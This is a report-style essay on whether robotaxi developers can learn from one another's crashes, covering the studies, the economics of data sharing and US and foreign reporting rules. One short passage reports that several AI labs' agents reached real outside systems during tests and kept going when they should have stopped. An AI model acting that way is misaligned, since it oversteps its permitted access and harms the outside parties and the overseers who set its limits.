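The last column matters as much as the number of days. Only the school-bus, construction and gate repairs have a public record for at least four months afterward, and the same kind of incident happened again after two of them. If the November construction-zone incidents had the same causes as the earlier ones, the construction repair was still unfinished after 214 days, when California barred the cars from its freeways.

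## Whether one developer's failure teaches another

Pooling incident data helps a developer only as far as other companies' failures carry over to its own cars. Waymo's competitors will meet the same freeway construction zones, but none of them runs Waymo's software. A competitor whose cars would also drive between the cones could use Waymo's incidents to find that out in a simulator before it happens on the road. The incidents don't much help a competitor whose cars would stay on the correct side of the cones.

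How far the lessons of one developer's failure carry over to another depends on the part of the failure in question. In the school-bus case, the hazard was a stopped bus with its stop arm out. The weakness was that the car misjudged when to drive on. The code fault was a clash between the software's new predictions and its features for priority vehicles.

### Hazard, weakness and code fault

Different developers' cars usually face the same hazards because they use the same public roads, though a robotaxi service that runs only at night, for example, never meets a school bus. Even when cars face the same hazard, they may not all fail, because another company's car may wait until the school bus's stop arm folds.

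A weakness in one developer's software carries over to another's when the two have made similar design choices. Software that rechecks ten times a second whether to drive on has 300 chances to leave too early when a school bus stands for 30 seconds, while software that commits to waiting until the bus's stop arm folds has far fewer. A competitor's engineers know which kind they have built, so they can judge from a short description of Waymo's weakness whether their own software might share it.

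A code fault in one developer's system rarely appears in a competitor's, because the competitor would need the same components connected in the same way. The main exception is software that several companies buy from one supplier. For example, two carmakers that install the same Mobileye system share its faults.

Three failures from earlier sections break down like this:

| Failure | Hazard | Weakness | Code fault |
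|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | A stopped school bus | The car drives on too early | New predictions upset the features for priority vehicles |
| Uber, Tempe | A person crossing a dark road away from a crosswalk | The car can't predict the path of someone it has detected | The software discards the path when the label changes |
| Cruise, San Francisco | A person under the car after a collision | The car moves without checking for people | The software mistakes the crash for a side impact |

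Some of the weaknesses are shared, even though the code faults are unrelated. The Uber and Cruise cars each detected a person, then acted without information they had held a moment before. A Waymo did the same in May 2026, when it drove off after passing traffic hid a police officer. An engineer who read about Uber's crash in 2018 could have asked what information her own car discards about a person it can no longer see or label, and might have tested it with an officer behind a lorry.

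This resemblance is much easier to see afterwards. The description "loses track of a person" fits many crashes, and an engineer who started from Uber's crash could write hundreds of tests before she thought of a hidden police officer. Two failures with similar descriptions may also be largely unrelated. A better check is to build a test from one company's failure and see whether another company's car fails it.

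### Training on another program's failures

The closest thing to a measurement is the experiment by Seyam and colleagues with two published driving programs, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. Training on scenes designed to make SparseDrive crash improved DiffusionDrive only about 37% as much as training on scenes designed to make DiffusionDrive itself crash.

Most of the loss probably comes from how the researchers made the scenes. They steered a simulated vehicle into the exact path SparseDrive had planned. If DiffusionDrive drove a metre further left, the vehicle might miss it, leaving little to correct. Real hazards aren't aimed at any particular program, so lessons from them may carry over better. But both programs drove in the same simulator, while competing companies' cars also have different sensors, which should make lessons carry over less well. The 37% could be too high or too low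 for Waymo and Zoox, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for them.

Whether one developer's failure is relevant to another depends partly on their sensors. Suppose one company's lidar scans with beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically and another's with beams 0.4 degrees apart. At 20 metres, the first company's beams are about 7 cm apart and the second's about 14 cm. The first lidar will nearly always hit a fire hose 7 cm thick, but the second will hit it only about half the time. If the second company's car drives over the hose because no beam touched it, the recording shows a fault that the first company's cars barely have. Tesla's cars can't have this fault because they use only cameras, though they might miss the same hose because of glare.

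The same difference affects training. At that distance, about 25 beams from the first lidar hit a person 1.75 metres tall, compared with 12 or 13 from the second. A network trained to recognise people using data from the first lidar would probably miss more of them with the second until its developer retrained it. Converting recordings from one sensor to another, as Waymo says its world model can do with ordinary video, would reduce this problem only if the conversion preserved the detail that caused the failure.

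The loss matters less for testing. SparseDrive's scenes may be poor training material for DiffusionDrive, but running them still shows whether DiffusionDrive crashes. Suppose a competitor publishes 100 hazards, and a developer runs them all in its simulator and finds that its own car fails in 20. The developer has learned of those failures even if only two of the competitor's fixes work in its software and it has to write the other 18 itself.

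### A warning to every developer

In July 2026, the US regulator told the developers of driverless cars, in a letter to them as a group, that over several months it had identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Because the letter was addressed to the whole group, it might suggest that the developers share a weakness.

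The letter identifies hazards that any developer can test, but it is much less informative about the weaknesses in the cars' systems. A car that drives past a flare may not have recognised it, while a car that blocks an ambulance may have recognised it but had no plan for getting out of its way. These failures need different corrections, even though both count as interference with first responders.

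The letter also names no company and gives no counts, so it doesn't establish that several developers' cars behave this way. Incident reports alone would hardly show whether they do, because Waymo drives so much more than its competitors. Suppose Waymo drives four million miles a week, all other driverless fleets together drive 200,000, and every car interferes with first responders equally often per mile. Of 20 incidents, about 19 would involve a Waymo, and the chance that all 20 did would be 38%. A list of 20 Waymo incidents could therefore mean that only Waymo has the problem, or that every fleet has it but the others have driven too little to have had an incident. To tell which, NHTSA would need to know how many emergency scenes each fleet had encountered.

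NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the cars lack a needed ability, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". If that is right, developers need one another's records less to discover the problem. A fleet that drives 40,000 miles a week and passes an emergency scene every 5,000 miles would pass eight a week, so its developer could learn from its own cars within days that they mishandle flares. The letter could still affect how soon the developer works on the problem, since NHTSA asked developers to focus their resources on it at once and planned to hear their solutions in meetings by the end of the month.

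Some first-responder scenes are still rare, such as an officer waving traffic through a red light from behind a fire engine. Pooled records would help more with these than with an ordinary ambulance with its siren on. Both fall under a broad heading such as "first responders", so developers could easily agree that they share the problem and then exchange only cases they all already have.

### Rockets, railways and drug trials

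Companies in other industries have been observing one another's failures for longer. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the space industry because a failed launch is hard to hide and records go back to Sputnik in 1957. Their data covered more than 4,600 orbital launches up to 2004, by 36 organisations in nine countries. Between 9% and 10% failed.

Madsen and Desai used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a failed launch changed with factors including an organisation's earlier failures and successes. They concluded that organisations learned from "their own and others' failures", as quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's blog post *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), but found no significant learning from anyone's successes.

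According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations also retained 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, they would lose half of what a failure taught in about six years, and half of what a success taught in about eight months.

strategy+business also reports that organisations with past failures went on to fail less often than organisations with none. Madsen and Desai's own claim, in the passage that Winnipeg Agilist quotes, is more modest. An organisation that failed improved on its own earlier record, but it didn't necessarily become more reliable than one that had succeeded.

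Organizations learned less from small failures than from large ones. In 2002, insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated little. When insulation later broke off during a launch of Columbia, the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. A long investigation then recommended 29 changes, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A robotaxi company could easily overlook a competitor's near miss, given that NASA overlooked its own.

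Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aimed for, and more from other railways' experience when the rate was well above or below that level. By analogy, a robotaxi company may give the least attention to a competitor's crash when its own crash rate is about where it expects.

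In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) later studied the same industry and period to see how companies learn from each other's accidents. A railway can copy what another railway did after its accident, adopt recommendations from an outside body that investigated the accident, or follow new rules based on accidents across the industry. Dahlin and Baum found that railways learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own, and that this learning came through outside recommendations and regulation. They concluded that "failures are too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

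This is strong support for sharing, but freight railways are a favourable case because they run similar trains on similar track, so a recommendation about brakes or signals can apply to all of them almost unchanged. Driving systems differ more, so an outside body would have to write its recommendations about hazards and weaknesses. NHTSA is moving in that direction. In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied its July letter, NHTSA announced that it had begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles and to draft its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

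There is also a statistical problem with much of this research. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the usual method on made-up records in which nobody learns anything. Suppose an organisation has a fixed 1% chance of failing at every attempt. Its record will consist of runs of successes, each ending in a failure. Within a run, the number of past failures stays the same while past successes pile up, so the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. A regression of the form

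chance of failure = a + b × past successes + c × past failures

then tends to make b positive and c negative. It looks as if successes made the organisation careless and failures made it careful, but the pattern comes from the way the method counts.

The paper applies the method to 41,704 liver transplants at 99 US centres, where about 1.2% of patients died within a day. Each such death at a centre seemed to lower the chance of another by 0.17 percentage points. But when the researchers assigned the deaths at random in the data, the apparent effect was twice as large, at 0.35 points. They then used a simpler comparison on more than 111,000 transplants. If a centre's previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's chance of dying that soon was about 0.7 points higher, which does not suggest that the centres learned from the earlier death.

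*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study and the 2007 railway study among those that used similar models, but doesn't claim to refute them, because their exact methods differ. The problem is also more serious when measuring what companies learn from their own failures than from competitors' failures. A company's own failure ends its run of successes and raises its count of failures, which creates the false pattern, while a competitor's failure does neither. But the count of competitors' failures can only rise over time, and rockets and trains became safer over those decades for many reasons, including better materials and electronics. A study has to separate these from whatever companies learned by watching one another.

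Drug development seems to be a contrary case. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) found that other companies' related failures made a biotech project more likely to fail, while their related successes made it less likely to fail.

But "failure" in this study meant that a company stopped a project, and stopping can be the right lesson. In December 2006, Pfizer discovered in late trials that its heart drug torcetrapib, on which it had spent $800 million, increased the risk of death. AstraZeneca then ended its own projects of the same type, while Merck slowed down, studied the underlying biology and continued. AstraZeneca was right if all such drugs were dangerous, and Merck was right if only Pfizer's compound was. Even in the first case, the study would count AstraZeneca's decision as a failure. Robotaxi developers who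 read about a competitor's crash must also decide whether the problem is specific to that competitor or shared by similar systems, but they can usually test this in simulation the same day.

The launch and railway studies make it plausible that companies learn from one another's failures, but we can't use them to estimate the rate at which lessons transfer between developers of driving software. The railway result on outside recommendations is probably the most useful finding, because it fits what happened after Davis-Besse, when no other control room received the warning as an instruction.

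### Failures already in the recordings

Several companies have reported similar failures in their AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached an outside company's systems. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed comparable events in their own tests.

The three layers apply here too. The hazard is a test that lets an agent reach a real system. The weakness is that the agent continues when it should stop, and the fault might be one wrong setting in one company's test environment. Fixing that setting doesn't help a competitor, but the competitor can check whether its own tests also let agents reach real systems and search its logs for cases where one did.

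The order of the disclosures is consistent with companies learning where to look from another company's disclosure, but it doesn't prove that they did. The companies were all testing more capable agents, so they might have found such events at about the same time anyway. Only a company's own account of why it started searching could show that the earlier disclosure was the reason.

Searching old logs is an advantage that the calculations for pooled mileage leave out. By those calculations, a large developer gains almost nothing from a small one, because its own cars will probably have the failure first. But they may have had it already without anybody noticing. Take a failure that occurs once per 50 million miles, and a fleet that has driven 100 million miles and whose developer notices one case in four. It should have had two cases on average. The chance that it had at least one and noticed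 none is

exp(−0.5) − exp(−2) ≈ 0.61 − 0.14 = 47%

The developer would then have evidence of the failure in its recordings but no reason to look for it. A one-line report from a company a fiftieth of its size would give it one. After reading about a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus, another developer could pull every recorded encounter with one and check what its own cars did.

A company can check its past driving for another developer's failure only if it kept the recordings. If it saves only the clips its triggers select, as Tesla does for most of its fleet's driving, it may have discarded trips in which a car smoothly passed a stopped school bus. It could write a trigger for stopped school buses the day it learned of the failure, but it would then have to wait for its cars to encounter more of them.

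## Whether competitors will share, and what the law makes them report

A one-line report from a small company could prompt a much larger one to recheck its old recordings, but only if the small company is willing to publish it. Developers rarely share more records of crashes and near misses than the law requires. The best evidence on why comes from people who work with those records.

### Twelve interviews

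For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations developing self-driving cars. They recruited through their own professional networks because companies' protectiveness of their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. Six interviewees worked in the conventional car industry and six in specialised automated-driving organisations, including one professor at a university. In 2023, each spoke by video for 50 to 90 minutes about how their organisation handled safety data, what they thought of sharing it and what they would prefer. Two of the researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes.

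All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained that self-driving cars around San Francisco Bay "just collect the same data over and over". They also thought companies could overcome obstacles stressed in earlier research, such as privacy and the volume of data. Most already blur people's faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse, and found two barriers that mattered more.

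One obstacle to sharing is that a crash dataset reveals how a company works. An interviewee explained that after a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, the rider is probably lying on the road, so his team looked for people lying on the ground. A competitor who received the resulting clips could work out the method. The format and labels reveal details of the sensors and machine-learning models, including some for prototypes that never went on sale. A collection of mistakes shows where the software is weak. Recordings of rare events also often show somebody breaking the law, such as a driver looking at a phone, which raises questions of liability.

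These datasets are also expensive. Engineers have to find a few dangerous seconds in an enormous amount of driving, and one interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. Sandhaus and colleagues describe sharing as "political and fraught" even within a company, presumably because a team that has paid for a dataset wants a say in who uses it.

The other barrier is that staff see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. They accepted that safe roads are a public good, but they thought the work of turning raw recordings into something useful made the result their company's property. "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one said. Kelley (2025) reports in *Why companies don't share AV crash data* that Hauke Sandhaus had expected the companies' data to have much more in common. If each company does hold something the others lack,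 sharing would be more valuable, but each company would also have more to lose.

Twelve interviews can show that a reason exists but not how common it is. Even if the twelve had been chosen at random, a view that none of them expressed could be held by up to 22% of such staff, at 95% confidence. Sandhaus and colleagues warn that people who agreed to talk may be more open than their coworkers, in which case the interviews understate the reluctance to share. The interviewees also gave a Western view, so the study doesn't cover Chinese developers. Most were engineers and researchers, and none was a company lawyer, so the people who would approve or block an exchange of crash records may worry more about lawsuits than the interviewees did.

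### Why the largest fleet has the least reason to share

Suppose two developers of equal size could exchange a year's incident records. Preparing and sharing them costs each company $3 million in staff time, legal risk and lost advantage. Receiving the other's records is worth $5 million. One company's result, in millions of dollars, depends on what both do:

| | The other shares | The other withholds |
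|---|---|---|
| It shares | +2 | −3 |
| It withholds | +5 | 0 |

Each company saves $3 million by withholding its crash records, whatever the other does, so neither shares, even though both would be better off if both did. Economists call a company that uses the other's records without sharing its own a free rider.

If a company can receive records only by contributing its own, it can no longer get the $5 million without sharing. It then gains $2 million by joining and nothing by staying out, so it has a reason to join.

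This rule works less well when one fleet is fifty times the size of the other. Pooling hardly shortens the large developer's wait for a rare failure, so the small company's records might be worth only $100,000 to it. It would lose $2.9 million by joining, so the threat of exclusion wouldn't persuade it to share. The small developer would then go without the large developer's records, which would have helped it most.

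Payment could solve this if there are enough small developers. With ten of them, the large company would receive records worth $1 million and still lose $2 million overall. If each small developer also paid the large company $250,000 a year, the large company would come out $500,000 ahead, and each small developer would still gain $1.75 million. This assumes that helping ten competitors costs the large company no more than helping one. That is roughly true of preparing the data, but the lost advantage would cost more with ten competitors.

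None of these figures counts the pedestrians whom competitors' cars avoid hitting because of shared data. Most of the benefit of sharing is missing from the companies' accounts, which is the usual argument for requiring them by law to share or paying them to do it. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend incentive programmes that help cover the cost of preparing the data.

### Lawsuits and recalls

Suppose the developer whose taxi drove over a fire hose tells its competitors in March that its software mistakes hoses for paint. In June, before the fix is ready, another of its taxis drives over a hose and injures a firefighter. The firefighter's lawyer can use the March warning to argue that the company knew about the fault. Lawyers could also use the warning against a competitor that received it, never tested its own cars and then had the same accident.

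Recall law adds to the risk of sharing, because a frank diagnosis sent to competitors would be good evidence that the manufacturer had found a defect it must report to NHTSA. A company can reduce this risk by sharing only after it has filed the recall, but by then its competitors' vehicles may have been driving for months without the warning.

Legal protection could remove part of this risk. Aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes, but a law for developers would have to protect companies. A closer model is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which covers US hospitals. Under the Act, analyses that a hospital prepares for a recognised safety organisation generally can't be used in court, but the patient's original medical record can. A similar law could protect the March warning but leave the taxi's log available to the firefighter's lawyer. The firefighter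 would then be no worse off than if the company had not shared the warning. A law that also protected the log would make sharing safer for companies by making it harder for injured people to prove their case.

Such a law shouldn't excuse a company from recalling a defective product, so it couldn't remove all the risk. It also wouldn't address the worries about competition that came up in the interviews.

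### Intermediaries and shared tests

A neutral intermediary could receive the records and pass on only what competitors need. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest universities for this role. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, because doing so would help their companies' reputations and reveal less to competitors. The researchers add that universities should refuse any agreement that doesn't commit to publishing adequate data. That condition would protect the public's interest, but it would also expose companies to some of the risks that make them hesitate to share.

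Intermediaries usually protect members by hiding which member submitted which data, as PARTS does for carmakers. Anonymity would do little to protect Waymo, because it drives such a large share of American driverless miles that readers would guess, usually correctly, that an anonymous incident involved one of its cars.

Companies that shared scenarios instead of logs would still reveal where their software fails. They would also give competitors the knowledge that interviewees found hardest to produce. Many said that identifying a safety problem often takes more time and money than solving it.

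A developer could hide its weaknesses by mixing scenarios its cars failed with ones they passed. If only ten of the 100 scenarios it contributes come from its own failures, a competitor can run all 100 without knowing which ten those were. In Kelley's article, Sandhaus proposes similar "exam questions" that every company's cars would have to pass. His co-author Qian Yang suggests that a federal agency could build a virtual city for such tests, and that companies would add cases their own cars already pass to look good.

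That motive is more reliable than generosity, but companies would share old failures sooner than new ones, because each would wait until it had fixed a fault before contributing a test for it. A company might also offer tests that suit its own sensors. An agency would have to add difficult cases itself, and it could take them from the crashes that developers must report.

### What American developers must report

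In June 2021, NHTSA ordered developers to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed together. Early in 2025, people speculated publicly that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency kept it but relaxed some of the reporting requirements. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs until April 2028.

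The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was switched on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. For driverless cars the deadlines are:

- Five days after the company learns of the crash, if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.
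- The 15th of the following month for less serious crashes, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

For driver-assistance crashes, companies need to file only the five-day reports, and since 2025 a tow-away alone no longer makes such a crash reportable. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised that change because it leaves the regulator with less data. A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

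The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It therefore doesn't cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. NHTSA had to learn of the Atlanta school-bus incident from the media.

After a public consultation, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced in May that the agency would leave the order unchanged for now. The agency rejected requests to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It estimates that developers of driverless systems will report about 5,400 crashes a year, and that each will take two hours to report. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to argue for wider reporting.

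### Why a crash report can't train a car

On the report form, companies enter facts such as the vehicle's movement before the crash, the damage and the most serious injury, then write a narrative. To train a driving network, engineers need the car's sensor recordings and an example of what the car should have done. A sentence such as "the vehicle struck a metal fence while turning" provides neither. Even a bare scenario that gives the two-dimensional positions of five road users ten times a second for ten seconds contains 1,000 numbers, and a camera recording contains far more.

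California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template*, which uses NHTSA's definitions, has separate boxes for whether video exists and whether data sent from the car exists, so competitors can learn that there is a video but can't watch it.

An engineer can still turn a narrative into a rough test. Sandhaus and colleagues cite researchers who have used police reports to reconstruct crashes for simulators. But she would have to guess the missing details, so she could easily build a scene that her own car handles even though it would fail in the real one.

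The company also writes its own narrative of the crash. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA on its San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged the woman it hit, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its incomplete reporting. A competitor that had read only those reports would have tested whether its cars brake for a person thrown into their path, but would have had no reason to test what they do after hitting someone.

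### Tesla's redactions

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its set limits, and the narrative. It must justify the request and mark the exact words it wants to hide. NHTSA publishes the rest every month.

Tesla used these exceptions for its robotaxis. In February, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reported the number of crashes and that some had caused minor injuries. It was harder to establish what the cars had been doing without the narratives.

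Previously hidden details of some Tesla robotaxi crashes became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that a remote operator was apparently driving in at least two of them. In July 2025, the safety monitor in the car asked a remote operator to take over, and the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. In other cases, robotaxis clipped other vehicles' mirrors, and one hit a dog, which survived.

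Tesla's two remote-driving crashes show a risk of remote driving. Before the disclosure, a competitor might have blamed Tesla's software for both and looked for the same weakness in its own software. The crashes are less relevant to other companies because their remote staff typically advise the car rather than steer it. The order still allows Tesla, or any other developer, to request redactions in future reports.

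### The missing mileage

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their fleets have driven, so the public can't work out crash rates from the reports alone. Fourteen crashes would be one every 20,000 miles if a fleet had driven 280,000 miles, but one every 100,000 if it had driven 1.4 million.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, found in 2026 that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It couldn't say whether any competitor's cars were better or worse because, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, only Waymo publishes its mileage.

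A fair comparison requires more than mileage. IIHS discarded about a quarter of Waymo's reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were too minor for a driver to report to the police. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Companies also sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the other way round, as NHTSA acknowledges.

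IIHS wants NHTSA to make every developer report its mileage, and Waymo supports more robust reporting. In May, NHTSA had already declined to require mileage. It argued that its reporting order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

That is a reasonable defence of the order as a tool for finding defects, because one crash with an odd cause deserves attention however far the fleet has driven. But the argument about burden is weak, since developers already know how far their cars drive. If each of the 67 driverless developers that NHTSA expects to report spent an hour a month reporting that distance, they would add about 800 hours a year to the programme's 19,208, or 4%.

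Mileage figures would also help a company with a high rate of a particular kind of crash find a competitor with a low rate and study what it did differently. The company would need the competitor's mileage before and after a software update to judge whether the update fixed the problem. Companies whose rates compare badly have an obvious reason not to volunteer their mileage, just as Waymo has one to publish its own.

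### Proposals in Washington

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents developers, has proposed a national repository for safety data, but Axios reported in July 2026 that legislation was stalled in Congress. That month Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, asked Congress for "national data-sharing initiatives" and a requirement that developers have formal safety management systems, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). His request doesn't specify whether competitors would see one another's records or whether only the government would see them. A bill introduced the same summer would set enforceable standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency services, along with hotlines and rules for keeping cars out of certain areas. It would address a shared hazard directly, without depending on companies to exchange data.

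On 26 June, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary evaluation and transparency programme for developers (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A month later, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium in which companies and experts will gather data for the first national performance standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). If developers contribute difficult scenes from their own driving, those standards could become something like Sandhaus's exam.

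### Rules in other countries

A 2022 EU regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report safety problems to regulators, but not to competitors. EU law also requires event data recorders in new cars, but Sandhaus and colleagues point out that these don't record where or when a crash happened, or what surrounded the car. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets owners of connected products pass the products' data on to others. Because developers often own their robotaxis, the Act gives competitors little access to robotaxi crash data.

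China's 2021 national trial rules require companies testing automated cars on public roads to tell local authorities within 24 hours about any crash that kills or seriously injures someone, and to submit a written analysis later. A separate national standard for on-board recorders took effect in 2026. These rules give officials a fuller account of a serious crash than NHTSA's form does, but they don't require developers to share that account with one another.

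The United Nations has gone further towards shared learning. Its guidelines for testing automated driving recommend using reports from cars in service to add scenarios to a common database and share lessons with the whole industry. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems that would require monitoring and reporting, and sent it forward for a vote in June. Such a regulation binds only countries that choose to apply it, and the United States isn't part of the underlying agreement.

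Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to appoint inspectors who can enter premises, demand records and examine vehicles after an incident. Their purpose under the Act is to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. An inspector could read a developer's full log and report the hazard and the weakness publicly without publishing the log itself. Such a report would be close to the outside recommendations that Dahlin and Baum found railways learned most from. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.
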